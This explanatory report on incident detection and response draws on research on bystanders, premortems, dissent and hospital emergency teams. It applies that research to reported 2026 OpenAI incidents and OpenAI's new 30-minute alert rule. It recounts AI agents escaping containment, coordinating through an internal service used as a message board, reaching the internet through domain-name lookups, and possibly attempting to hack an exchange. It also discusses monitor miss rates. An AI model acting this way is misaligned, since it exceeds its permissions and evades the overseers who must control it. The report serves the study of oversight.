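Giving one person the duty to act addresses the tendency to take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In an experiment Thomas Moriarty published in 1975, an experimenter posing as a sunbather left a radio unattended on a beach, and an accomplice stole it. People nearby intervened 95% of the time if the owner had asked them to watch the radio, and 20% of the time if the owner had only spoken to them about something else. Those who had agreed to watch may also have been more likely to notice the theft. An odd log entry is harder to interpret than a theft, so a duty officer may still judge it harmless.

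### Measuring what a search would miss

An assessor can guard against false reassurance by writing down in advance what evidence a serious event would produce by a given time, and how likely a search would be to find it. No study seems to have directly tested whether this improves judgments in emergencies. The method is supported by Bayes' rule and by laboratory findings that people reason well about the absence of evidence when they know how likely the evidence was to be detected.

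People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A human reviewer's score on a test with many dangerous cases may therefore overstate how well they will do in ordinary work, where such cases are rare.

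Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into real X-ray images and counting how many the screeners catch. OpenAI is adding similar automated probes that regularly test whether its controls detect intrusions. Even if a monitor catches all 20 planted intrusions, its true miss rate could still be about 14%, and it may do worse on kinds of attack that nobody thought to plant.

If OpenAI's staff had written such a forecast when they restarted evaluations on 7 July, they would have had to name the monitor that would alert them if agents escaped again. The main monitor was not running, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed to the company having underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Underestimating the model thus also made the company less likely to discover its mistake.

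### Premortems, dissent and fresh eyes

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. An incident team could imagine that it is next week and the alert it judged minor turned out to signal a disaster. The exercise makes people consider explanations that don't fit their current view of the situation and lets them voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

There is less evidence for the premortem than its reputation suggests. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the technique in 2007, credited a 1989 study with finding that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. But that study, by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly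 by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or listing only its faults did. The experiment did not establish that people were overconfident to begin with, so their lower confidence may not have been an improvement.

Groups can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that this led people to think of more arguments for their initial view, whereas someone who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) studied 201 employees and managers who had reached a preliminary decision and could ask for more information. Real disagreement within the group reduced their preference for information supporting that decision more than a devil's advocate did.

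Real dissent can help even when the dissenters are wrong. In 2006 another team led by Schulz-Hardt gave 135 groups of three a choice of job candidates and divided the information so that no member could identify the best one alone. Groups whose members began with different favourites chose correctly more often, even when no member had favoured the best candidate. Disagreement made them exchange more of what they knew, as two departments would need to do if each held one warning sign.

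A manager can find people who already disagree, even though sincere disagreement can't be ordered. During Columbia's flight, for example, Linda Ham could have asked the engineers assessing the damage whether they wanted photographs.

Some of the most striking evidence is for bringing in a fresh assessor, though little of it is recent. David Woods (1984) analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews. The crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions, but corrected none of their wrong diagnoses until an outsider intervened. An outsider who already knows the first diagnosis may be less useful. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had matched years earlier, and told them that the prints came from a notorious false match. Four of the five no longer called them a match.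 Five experts are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result supports hiding the first label until the new assessor has written an opinion.

METR has proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst AI incidents. These researchers would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would probably come too late to correct the framing of the current incident, though it could do so in time for the next one. Ajeya Cotra's early misunderstandings suggest that outsiders should examine some of the raw evidence before they read the company's account.

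### Fixed triggers in hospitals

Fixed triggers and direct routes are meant to stop warnings from weakening as they pass through an organization. The MERIT study, a large randomized trial published in 2005, tested both by assigning 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce medical emergency teams. Any staff member could call the team directly if a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs crossed a set limit.

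Staff in these hospitals called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. Yet the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was almost the same, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions against 5.9, and the difference could easily be chance. Even with written limits, staff still had to decide to call, and they had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

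Later evidence is more favourable. Ritesh Maharaj and colleagues pooled 29 studies in 2015 and found that hospitals with such teams had about 13% fewer deaths among adult patients. Most of those studies compared the same hospital before and after it introduced a team, so other improvements in care may account for part of the reduction.

Evidence on reversing the burden of proof is less direct. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of default options, such as automatic enrolment unless people opt out, and found that defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average. A rule that work stops unless someone justifies continuing is also a default, but a manager with a deadline has a stronger motive to override it than most people in those studies had.

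### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rule that combines a fixed trigger, a deadline and a reversed burden of proof. OpenAI aims for its automated monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate.

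On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the evaluation continued because on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because they had confirmed that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route to other machines. A pause that day would have come before 29 June, when agents first ran their own plug-ins on the service.

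But the June alert might not have triggered the rule. Staff might not have rated network scanning as severe during a hacking test, or they might have called the alert a "false positive" because such tests involve scanning. The rule works only if staff call an alert "false" when the activity did not happen or stayed within its permitted limits, and not just because they can explain it.

OpenAI's planned escalation protocol would close part of this gap. It lists behaviours that must trigger escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents in separate runs. The second item describes the message board almost exactly. However, a list drawn up after an incident will catch a repeat of that incident more reliably than a new kind of incident. OpenAI was also still developing the severity levels when it published the plan in August.

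A one-hour delay between activity and pause looks short enough for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters. A quicker attack would need an automatic stop. OpenAI is building one for when paged staff don't respond.

### What the rule would cost in false alarms

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gets two real severe alerts and 200 false ones a year, and staff clear 80% of the false ones in time. The rule would then cause 40 unnecessary six-hour pauses a year.

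| False severe alerts a year | Share cleared within 30 minutes | Unnecessary pauses | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 10 days |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 25 days |
| 2,000 | 80% | 400 | 100 days |

The pauses in the first row add up to about 3% of a year, or less if each pause stops only one of many runs. By comparison, Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's new monitoring systems, which reads signals inside the model as it produces text, adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On the first row's figures, a rule that prevented one such incident a year would save more time than it lost.

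The rule would lead to 42 pauses a year, including two for real alerts. If a pause always prevents the harm, the rule is worthwhile when a real incident is more than 21 times as bad as a six-hour pause. If a pause works only one time in ten, the incident would have to be more than 210 times as bad, and a break-in at another company could plausibly be that harmful.

The third row is far less attractive, and that many alerts would also change how people behave. Staff who get five or six severe alerts a day may start clearing them without checking them properly, because of alarm fatigue or lack of time. Managers may redefine "severe" so that fewer alerts qualify, much as NASA's managers called a foam loss an "action" instead of an anomaly. The resulting drop in pauses would look like better safety. The random checks of dismissed alerts suggested earlier could reveal this if they also covered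 downgraded alerts.

### The escape of 20 September

A real escape soon tested the new system. On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its reforms.

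Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had broken the rules for 11 days before an alert exposed them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, about two hours beyond the limit the rule was meant to set, before someone stopped it by hand.

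These accounts do not explain why nobody stopped the run sooner. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, which would be another case of someone wrongly taking silence as a sign that all was well. Requiring staff to confirm that a run has stopped would be an easy remedy. In July, AISI's staff had stopped the related evaluations within about an hour of detecting their own incident.

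OpenAI's later response was far more forceful. It suspended training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested it by attacking the system again. It also decided to abandon the involved model's training run and start over. The escape, in which an agent asked a chatbot for help, had done little damage, so the company evidently treated it as evidence about its controls rather than judging it by the harm.

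The alert of 20 September shows that the monitors can catch an escape, but not how many they miss. Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. If the agent was OpenAI's, we would also need to know whether the monitors flagged that attempt.

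The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a related system for customers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. To judge the 30-minute rule, outsiders would need to know how many severe alerts it has covered, how many of those alerts staff cleared in time, how many runs they paused, and how many of the cleared alerts later proved real.
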